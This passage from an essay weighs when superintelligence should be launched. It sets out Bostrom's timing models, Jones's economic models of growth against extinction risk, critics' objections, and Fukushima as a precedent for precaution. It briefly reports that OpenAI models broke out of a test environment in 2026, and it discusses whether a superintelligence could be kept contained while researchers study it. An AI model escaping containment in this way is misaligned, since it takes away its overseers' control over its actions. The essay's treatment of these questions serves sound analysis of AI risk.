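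If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent when people gain 1,360 years, and from 33.3 to 66.7 per cent when they gain 20.

Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could stop ageing. Someone who gives it a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise expects no gain, can still expect to live an average of 176 years after a safe launch, which puts the limit at 77 per cent. The limit stays high because the possible gain is so large that even a one-in-ten chance of it accounts for most of that average.

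### Waiting for safer systems

Developers can also delay the launch, which gives researchers time to make it safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year, but one person in 40 dies each year, and people who die before the launch can't benefit from it.

If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting for the first year lowers it by two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80 per cent chance of saving them, so the delay also loses about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent instead, the first year of waiting lowers it by five points and loses only 1.25, so waiting is worthwhile and remains so for 9.4 years.

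In general, people should stop waiting when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls (0.105 if it falls by a tenth a year). With these numbers, that level is about 19 per cent. If the risk starts at *p*₀, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

and if *t* is negative, the best time to launch is now. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

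| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an earlier launch. If progress is very slow, people die while they wait and get little extra safety in return. If it is very fast, the risk soon becomes small, so there is no reason to wait longer. The longest delays come from a very high initial risk and slow progress. For example, a risk that starts at 99 per cent and falls by 0.1 per cent a year justifies a wait of 58 years.

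Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, where a reader rebuilt the model and found a misprint. Bostrom's table lists the best delay as 14.3 years for a risk that starts at 95 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, but the correct figure is about 31.4 years.

A more serious problem is that the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which is more than 500,000 people a day, three times Bostrom's own figure of 170,000. He chose that rate because it gives the right average lifespan, but most people die old, so far fewer of the people alive today will die in the next ten years than the model implies. The actual death rate is a little under 0.8 per cent a year. With that rate in his formula, the best delay for a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year is roughly ten years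 instead of eight months.

### The value of distant years

The calculation so far counts a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom also applies a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The limit in the now-or-never model then falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

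Discounting also lengthens many of the delays. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If it starts at 80 per cent, the delay grows from 14 years to 76. When safety progress is fast, discounting hardly matters, because the wait is short anyway.

The prospect of better lives after the launch favours launching sooner. If life becomes twice as good, an immediate launch is again best in the 50 per cent case, even with discounting. If the improvement is large enough, discounting itself favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. But no improvement makes an immediate launch best at every level of risk, since people can wait for better odds of the same reward. With a 3 per cent discount rate and a risk that falls by a tenth a year, waiting is better however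 large the improvement if the risk starts above about 34 per cent.

Bostrom's last adjustment is for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails, even with $10,000 thrown in. He therefore values each additional year of life a little less than the one before, to a degree typical in health economics, while keeping the discount rate and the doubled quality of life. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its level each year, the best delay is now 8.4 years, with a 20.6 per cent chance that the launch kills everyone. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent of its level each year, the best delay is 4.4 years and the chance is 47.9 per cent. Launching at these risks can still come out best, despite the discounting and the reluctance to gamble, partly because the calculation assumes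 that life afterwards is twice as good. With discounting alone, the best delays in these two cases are longer, at 11.3 and 29 years.

These figures are less precise than they look. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the risk of extinction, and Sunstein's question about where such percentages come from applies to the whole calculation. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

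### A short pause just before release

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they could then run experiments on it and use it to help with the research. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about the first four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent a year for the five years after that, and 2 per cent a year from then on. These rates would cut the risk by nearly half in the first 16 months.

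On these assumptions, the most valuable pause is a short one after the system is ready. Suppose superintelligence is five years away and safety work lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. If today's risk is 20 per cent, the best pause lasts about nine months; if it is 50 per cent, about 16 months. Someone who could also speed up development would, in the 50 per cent case, skip the five years and then pause for 16 months. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

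Bostrom's advice depends on a burst of safety progress once the system is built, which he assumes because it seems plausible. If researchers learned no faster from a finished system than from its predecessors, they would have no special reason to hurry towards it. The plan also requires them to keep a superintelligence contained while they study it, though far weaker OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in 2026.

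Competition could also easily turn a policy of hurrying first and pausing later into one of hurrying without a pause. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, if anyone is clearly ahead. A company that paused alone for 16 months would probably lose its lead, so a pause of the length he recommends would often need an agreement between rivals.

He also considers a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Researchers test it repeatedly, and the probability that it fails a test equals the risk of a catastrophe at that moment, so a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone passes four tests out of five on average. Developers then do best to launch sooner after passes and later after failures. Such weak tests help only slightly, raising the expected value of the outcome by 0.06 to 3.6 per cent in his eight scenarios.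 Tests that could distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk would presumably help more.

### How pauses can go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If the pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Badly written rules could slow useful products without making anything safer. Development might move to less cooperative countries or, if the law exempted national security, to the armed forces. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively afterwards. A brief moratorium could also become permanent.

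The danger depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company that uses up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium is more likely to last too long or to push work into the military. A strictly enforced international ban might avoid that problem, but it is the most likely to become permanent, because work could not continue anywhere else. He is more hopeful about a short agreement in which, for example, America and China suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

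A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that many of the items on Bostrom's list describe failed pauses. The commenter says a real pause would also stop research on better algorithms and would last until people agreed that it was safe to resume. That is a reasonable description of what many AI risk advocates want, but they can't be sure of getting it, so the calculation should include the chance of a botched pause. Steel's consistency requirement also involves checking a remedy's side effects. But hurrying can be botched too, and Bostrom gives no comparable list of how that could happen.

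### Whose interests count

Taking the impersonal view, Bostrom once reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated how many people could live in our part of the universe if humanity settled it. Even on his most conservative assumptions, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can realistically cause last for years or decades. Since 1 per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, he concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

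Bostrom's 2026 paper does not reverse his 2003 position. He had already written in 2003 that someone who takes the person-affecting view must weigh safety against speed, because people alive today could die of old age before the benefits arrive. He made the same point in his 2014 book, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of it. In 2026 he worked out the person-affecting view in detail, which he had not done in 2003.

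The impersonal view does not justify waiting for millions of years in practice, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. If only humanity's survival matters and other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, that chance replaces the death rate in Bostrom's formula. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is then 29 years, compared with his eight months. Most earlier models of the timing problem, including one by the economist Charles Jones, took the impersonal view. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept even more risk.

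Even a little concern for future people lengthens the best delay considerably. The reader who found the misprint asked what would happen if today's people gave up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, they would wait 11 years and expect to live for 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 if they launched at the time best for themselves. The longer wait would cut the chance of extinction at launch from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. Every combination of initial risk and rate of progress in Bostrom's main table then favoured a delay of at least four years, including those that had favoured an immediate launch.

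Interests differ among living people too. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone, so waiting ten years adds very little to her risk of dying, while her 85-year-old great-grandmother would probably die during the wait. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that a society that prioritises the worst off should hurry more. He rejects the argument for waiting that people over about 70 have already had a full life and would gain little from more years. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

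Whether delay is justified, and whether the accelerationists' charge is fair, therefore depends largely on whose interests count. An AI risk advocate who counts future people can consider the forgone benefits, admit that a pause will lead to millions of deaths, and still support it because extinction would prevent vastly more lives. But many advocates also appeal to the survival of their listeners and their listeners' children. If that is their whole case for a long pause, they have to show that the risk is high enough, and that safety research is improving fast enough, for the pause to be in those people's interest.

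### Consent and what people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, but he finds the new paper reckless. His main complaint is that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström (2025) had discussed consent the year before in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, which describes a taxi ride with two close relatives. A bridge ahead starts to open, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström thinks that requiring permission from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban on superintelligence, which even he finds excessive, but he wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

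The taxi comparison understates the possible benefits, since its passengers would save five minutes and Bostrom's patients might gain centuries. It better illustrates the duty to ask permission, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent even for an excellent operation.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raised a similar objection in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writing that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still analyse the options to inform it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also implies that the calculation does not entitle anyone to launch superintelligence.

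Häggström's demand also has a difficulty, because a majority that votes to wait decides for dying people too, some of whom would rather take the risk. He treats launching as needing permission and waiting as the default, but a terminally ill person might take the opposite view.

Häggström also objects that people want more than long and pleasant lives. He guesses that the average person would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030. Bostrom thinks people's concerns for each other roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But these concerns can cancel out only among people who are alive, and nothing in the calculation offsets a person's wish for humanity to continue after her own death. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that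 such wishes belong in an analysis of existential risk, which he has put off.

It is unclear how strong those wishes are. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people had happy lives. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. These points are compatible, because most people probably care about humanity's future much less than Bostrom did in 2003, but more than his 2026 calculation assumes, which gives it no weight. The reader's experiment with a 10 per cent sacrifice suggests that even a little concern is enough to justify waiting for years.

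Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he leaves the impersonal view for future work a "deniability clause". If critics attack the advice, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one view implies. Kulveit likewise expects people to repeat the surgery analogy and forget the assumptions. Bostrom accepted that this was plausible and said it happens to much of his work. He writes that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, but readers will probably remember the slogan he then offers about how fast to go.

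### Medicine without superintelligence

The commenter DaystarEld argues that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* neglects the obvious alternative that ordinary medicine might greatly extend life in the next few decades. Bostrom grants that this would change his results. He writes that if people could foresee a 90 per cent cut in the rate of ageing within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time. In one scenario where the risk starts at 80 per cent, a collapse in the death rate lengthens the best pause from about six years to 18, or to 34 with a lower discount rate. He models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is.

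In reply, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said that it has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late. His answer supports the case for a pause at the frontier more than he suggests, because if today's models can already help researchers slow ageing, a pause that leaves those models in use would lead to fewer deaths than his main tables imply.

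### What the 97 per cent figure means

An average can hide who benefits, and Bostrom's limit of 97 per cent requires nearly everyone to get the treatment. One commenter asks what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got the 1,400 years. Humanity's average would barely rise above 40 years, and by the now-or-never formula a launch would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction were below about one in 78,000.

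Another commenter noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the fraction of people whom a launch is expected to kill. A launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity and give the other 3 per cent another 1,400 years each would average 42 years per person. That is more than 40, so the now-or-never model favours it. Almost everyone would call this launch monstrous, but the commenter argues that it is better than a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have descendants.

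Bostrom answered that 97 per cent is only the level of risk below which a launch raises average life expectancy on the given assumptions, and was never meant as an acceptable level. He built the later models because the first one ignores factors such as the distribution of benefits and people's reluctance to gamble. The commenter replied that the same comparison applies to the later models, using whatever risk remains when launching is the best choice under them, so that a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone is compared to the certain death of one person in five.

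Bostrom also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. Most people would agree, but in his models a death caused by a launch has the same weight as a death from old age that a launch would have prevented.

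## Jones's models of economic growth and extinction risk

Bostrom measures the harm of delay in years of life lost, but accelerationists also complain about lost income. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) tries to put income and extinction on one scale. He imagines a planner deciding for everyone how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of running it raises consumption per person by 10 per cent, about five times the usual American growth rate, and carries the same small chance of killing everyone. When the planner switches the AI off, the growth and the danger stop, and the survivors keep their higher income. Jones deliberately chose an optimistic growth rate, and he says his two figures for the risk, 1 and 2 per cent a year, are made up.

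To compare income with lives, the planner needs a price for a year of life. The figures that American policymakers use imply about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as *δ* × *v* is less than *g*, where *δ* is the yearly extinction risk, *v* is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption (about 6), and *g* is the growth rate. If growth is 10 per cent, the planner switches the AI on at a risk of 1 per cent, because the expected loss of life is equivalent to 6 per cent of consumption. At a risk of 2 per cent the loss is equivalent to 12 per cent, so the planner never switches it on.

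### Why ten times the income may not be worth the risk

How long the planner continues depends on diminishing marginal utility: the richer people already are, the less an extra dollar adds to their wellbeing, or "utility". On one of the curves Jones uses, being dead scores 0 and a year at today's average American consumption scores 6. Doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5, and doubling it again raises it to 6.75, but no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

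On this curve, ten times today's consumption gives a utility of 6.9. If getting it means a 20 per cent risk of death, expected utility is 0.8 × 6.9, or about 5.5, which is below today's 6. People should refuse any risk above 13 per cent. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. Ten times today's consumption then gives 8.3, which would justify a risk of up to 28 per cent.

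Economists use a number, *γ*, to describe how fast the curve flattens. It is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for the curve with a ceiling of 7, and a value of 3 means the curve flattens even faster. The table gives the planner's best choices when the AI carries a 1 per cent risk each year.

| Utility | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
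| Logarithmic (*γ* = 1) | 40 | 55-fold | 67% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 96% |
| *γ* = 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 98% |

The planner stops because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. At a 1 per cent risk, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Consumption must rise 55-fold to reach that point with logarithmic utility, but only by 57 per cent when *γ* is 2.

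The choice of curve therefore matters a great deal, and the evidence about it is awkward for advocates of caution. The economist Danial Lashkari discussed Jones's later work at a conference. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* reports that studies of how much more people pay for safety as their incomes rise imply a *γ* of about 0.3 to 0.8, which would make the planner accept even more risk than logarithmic utility does. Jones points out that when *γ* is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. He finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses higher values. An accelerationist could object that this rejects an assumption because of its conclusion. But the studies compare people with fairly ordinary incomes, so they provide little evidence about how much anyone would gain from becoming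 55 times richer.

### Lives against lives

In a second version of the model, the planner either launches the AI at once, with a one-time risk of killing everyone, or never launches it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest risk of extinction worth taking if AI raises growth to 10 per cent, or if it makes consumption infinite immediately. He then repeats the calculation for an AI that also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

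| Utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people soon get close to the ceiling on utility. Longer lives justify a much bigger risk, because the planner is then weighing years of life gained against lives lost to extinction, and an additional year of life doesn't lose its value the way an additional dollar does.

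The planner discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, and a 1 per cent annual death rate raises the total discount to 2 per cent. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5 per cent, which makes the future worth a third more. That gain would justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction even with no economic growth.

Jones does not calculate the effect of a short delay, but it can be worked out from the same assumptions. If *γ* is 2 and AI only speeds up growth, launching a year later loses about 0.2 per cent of the value of the future, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. If AI also halves the death rate, the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.6 points. Lost growth is therefore a rather weak objection to a one-year pause. Lost cures are a stronger objection, as long as narrow AI could not provide them without the dangerous system.

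Caring more about the future can lead the planner to accept a higher risk of extinction. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the case with infinite consumption and a *γ* of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 per cent if AI does not affect mortality, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate, because future generations would live longer too. Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety first does not apply here, because Jones's planner must launch AI now or never and cannot wait for a safer system.

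### What Americans gave up during Covid-19

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much a country should spend to make it safer. He begins with the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), mainly by limiting their economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He then cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If those estimates are anywhere near right, a country that treated the two dangers alike would spend a great deal on AI safety.

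Jones's comparison with the pandemic suggests that some opponents of AI precaution could also be accused of selectivity. Anyone who thought the sacrifices of 2020 were worthwhile, and who believes AI poses even a 1 per cent risk of extinction, needs a reason for refusing to make similar sacrifices now. The argument doesn't apply to people who thought the lockdowns were a mistake. Jones does not claim that 4 per cent of GDP was the right amount to give up, and he warns that the pandemic was relatively short.

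Jones also gives an argument that does not depend on Covid-19. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 5 to 10 per cent of income a year, provided the money eliminates the whole risk. The calculation counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

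Jones models how much to spend on reducing extinction risk from AI, given that money probably can't eliminate all of it. In his main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Half of that risk cannot be removed, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. When he varies the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best amount averages 8.1 per cent, although in a third of them it is zero because the risk is tiny or the spending hardly works. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he recommended spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

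The 15.8 per cent figure is inconsistent with Jones's own value of a life. Spending that share of GDP each year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at today's GDP. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to include the effect of ten years of spending on the risk, but only one year of the cost. If the full cost were included and the other assumptions kept, the best amount to spend on a 1 per cent risk would be nothing. Spending would become worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 per cent, and at 5 per cent the best amount would be roughly 8 per cent of GDP a year. Very large spending could still be justified after this correction, but only if the risk is closer to the researchers' estimates than to the 1 per cent Jones considers sufficient.

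Past behaviour can also support the opposite conclusion. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published comment on Jones, compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. Chevalier estimates that America's asteroid defence programme cost about $3 billion and cut the chance of a strike that wipes out the American population by 12 in a million over ten years. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,000 expected lives at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the value Jones would use for a life.

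The Covid-19 figures are closer to hers than they first appear. At today's incomes, 4 per cent of GDP is $3,400 per person. If that had removed the entire 0.3 per cent risk of death, Americans would have paid about $1.1 million per life saved. The measures prevented only some of the deaths, so the actual cost per life was higher, but the comparison still gives only weak support to a value of $10 million.

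The amount of spending needed to be consistent with the past therefore depends heavily on which past decision one chooses. Low spending on asteroid defence may have been a mistake. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60 per cent of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority, and she suggests that the public may struggle to judge how much it is worth spending to prevent a very unlikely disaster. She also points out that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, while a country that pays to prevent extinction also protects the rest of the world.

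### One planner for the whole world

That might lead a country not to pay, but the planner in *The A.I. Dilemma* has no rivals and can stop AI everywhere, which no real government or company can do. Jones told Gilson that the AI laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down. Chevalier worries that if America restricted AI, countries with more to gain from growth would take more risks.

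In Jones's model, poorer populations would accept more risk from AI. If *γ* is 2, a planner for average Americans would start the AI at any yearly extinction risk below 1.7 per cent. A planner for people who consume half as much would accept any risk below 4 per cent, because the extra income would do more for them. Extinction would kill both populations, so if the poorer country started the AI at a risk between those limits, the richer country would be exposed to a risk its own planner would have rejected.

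Jones also assumes that stopping ends the danger, and he leaves safety research out of the model. He acknowledges that waiting might be best while researchers can still lower the risk. An extension on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, lets the planner pause first. In August 2025 its author corrected an error in the code and found that some pauses were worthwhile after all. Whether to pause depends on how much a pause would improve safety, as in Bostrom's calculation.

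Jones's later model has the reverse problem, because it lets a country buy safety without slowing AI down. Lashkari objects that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *i think we will be ok*. He argues that drastically slowing AI's improvement is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence, and that nobody will do it because AI is too valuable. If so, a country would gain safety mostly by giving up growth, and could not avoid that loss by giving researchers more money.

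### Who gets the growth, and how much there might be

In Jones's models everyone gets the same share of the growth, but a newer study that he co-wrote suggests that workers might get hardly any of it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which the American economy is growing by 15 per cent a year by 2030 and labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Anthropic, the AI company whose institute published the study, reports in its summary, *What will our economic future look like?*, that total labour income would barely change. Workers would then be accepting a risk of extinction mainly to enrich people who own capital, unless governments redistributed the gains. Because an extra dollar benefits rich people less, the planner should also give such growth less weight.

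The study attaches no probability to the extreme scenario and leaves out catastrophic risk. Other experts disagree widely about growth. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 1.5 per cent to GDP over a decade, according to Business Today's *'AI won't take your job anytime soon'* (October 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. The economists Moll and Imas, who report his forecast in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline, and even that would double the economy in about 15 years.

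The data so far can't settle the dispute. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on productivity growth still appears small. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can) when most economists do not.

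These forecasts greatly affect how much risk growth alone can justify. If growth would continue at its normal 2 per cent without AI, only the extra growth counts. By Jones's rule, Amodei's forecast would justify starting the AI at a yearly extinction risk of at most 1.3 to 2.2 per cent. Moll and Imas's baseline would justify at most 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, and Acemoglu's estimate only about 0.025 per cent.

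Jones thinks high growth and high risk go together, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. Accelerationists therefore can't simply combine the highest growth forecast with the lowest estimate of danger. If AI has only the modest economic effects Acemoglu forecasts, it might well be safe, but then a pause would reduce growth only slightly.

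## Nuclear power as a precedent for AI

Bostrom and Jones had to assume how dangerous AI is. Accelerationists who compare AI with nuclear power can appeal to history instead, because economists have estimated how many people died because several countries turned against nuclear power.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the comparison in *Should GPT exist?* (2023), while working at OpenAI on ways to detect AI-written text. People had been telling him that companies should stop developing chatbots like ChatGPT, or withdraw them, until they were safe. Aaronson answered that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s had also felt sure they were saving the world, and that he had never read of one who had any doubts. In his account, the activists burdened reactors with bureaucracy and made them ever more expensive, which forced countries to burn more fossil fuel and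 helped cause today's climate crisis.

Aaronson declines to endorse anyone's detailed forecast of AI's future, whether utopia or extinction, and he allows that the anti-nuclear activists could be right if global warming prevents an ice age. He was mainly defending the chatbots of early 2023, which had killed nobody as far as he knew. For more powerful systems, he might accept up to a 2 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe if everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. One commenter thought nobody could reasonably put the risk below 30 per cent.

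### What the comparison has to show

Accelerationists often go further than Aaronson and treat nuclear power as evidence that restricting AI would be a mistake. That argument requires the restrictions on nuclear power to have killed more people than they saved, which doesn't follow from reactors being safer than activists believed. Precaution must also have been what stopped the reactors, since utilities would not have built reactors they couldn't afford even without the restrictions.

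For the nuclear precedent to apply, AI risk advocates must also be likely to repeat the activists' mistake, and whether they are depends on what that mistake was. A commenter on *Should GPT exist?* suggests that most of the activists expected oil to run out soon and so could not have foreseen decades of extra fossil fuel use. If so, they misjudged energy supplies, and we can infer little about AI from their error. But they may have feared reactors because radiation was new and dramatic while smoke was familiar, which is the kind of bias Sunstein describes. In that case, AI risk advocates could be making the same mistake, since AI is also new and dramatic.

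Even if nuclear power and AI were very similar, that would not show that a particular advocate applies precaution selectively. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, support nuclear energy, so they can accept the lesson about reactors and dispute only that it applies to AI.

### Deaths in the cold after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Within 14 months the country had shut down all its reactors. Two ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, but no others restarted until August 2015. Power companies burned imported fuel instead, which raised fossil fuels' share of electricity from 62 to 88 per cent and made electricity more expensive.

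Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how many people died because they heated their homes less. They used the fact that electricity prices rose by different amounts in different regions. By the end of 2014, electricity cost 38 per cent more in the Tokyo region, where reactors had supplied 28 per cent of the power, and 15 per cent more in Chugoku, where they had supplied 3 per cent. Companies needed the government's permission to raise household prices and had to justify each increase by their costs, so a sudden rise in demand for heating could not have pushed prices up.

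The economists used monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities between 2007 and 2014. They found that a 10 per cent price rise cut households' electricity use by about 3 per cent, after a delay of a month or two because people learned the new price from their bills. They also estimated that each additional hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028 per cent, compared with an hour of mild weather, and that a 10 per cent price rise made freezing hours about a third deadlier. The additional deaths were from heart and circulatory disease, which is consistent with cold as the cause, since it thickens the blood and narrows blood vessels. In milder weather, higher prices had no detectable effect on deaths. That makes other explanations less likely, because a general decline in people's health or incomes would probably have raised deaths in mild weather too.

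Neidell and colleagues attribute 320 deaths a year in the cities they studied to higher electricity prices, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. Because those cities contain 28 per cent of Japan's population, the researchers estimate more than 4,500 deaths nationwide. For the accident, they cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and a newspaper's count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. They conclude that closing the reactors contributed to more deaths than the accident did.

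This conclusion depends on extending the estimate to the whole country, because 1,280 is slightly less than the accident's total of 1,362. The estimate also appears to count the entire price rise as an effect of the closures. Prices rose by 14 per cent even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, partly because oil was expensive at the time, so some of the rise elsewhere would probably have happened without the closures. Subtracting 14 points from the increases in the Tokyo region and in Kansai, where prices rose by 29 per cent, would remove between a third and a half of the deaths. The national figure would then be roughly 2,300 to 2,800, still higher than the accident's total.

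The accident's toll is also the wrong comparison, because closing other reactors could only prevent future accidents. If the closures led to 4,500 deaths in four years, they saved lives on balance only if they prevented an accident as deadly as Fukushima about every 15 months. Even with the lower figures, they would have had to prevent one about every two years, and Japan had run reactors for more than 40 years before its first. By this comparison, the closures look considerably worse than they did in the 2019 paper. Nearly all the deaths in the accident's total came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution, although more people might have died of radiation without it.

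The *Journal of Health Economics* published the study in 2021 under a more neutral title, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*. A working-paper version with that title, revised in December 2022, contains the same estimates of 1,280 and 4,500 deaths from cold and still compares them with the accident's toll. But the comparison is no longer in the abstract, and Neidell and colleagues no longer write that the precautionary principle did more harm than good. They added that a future meltdown might kill far more people than Fukushima, and that the accident displaced many people and left land that is expensive to clean up. The evidence for the deaths from cold is as strong as before, but the economists now treat them as one harm of closing reactors, to weigh against the dangers of keeping them open.

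### Germany's return to coal

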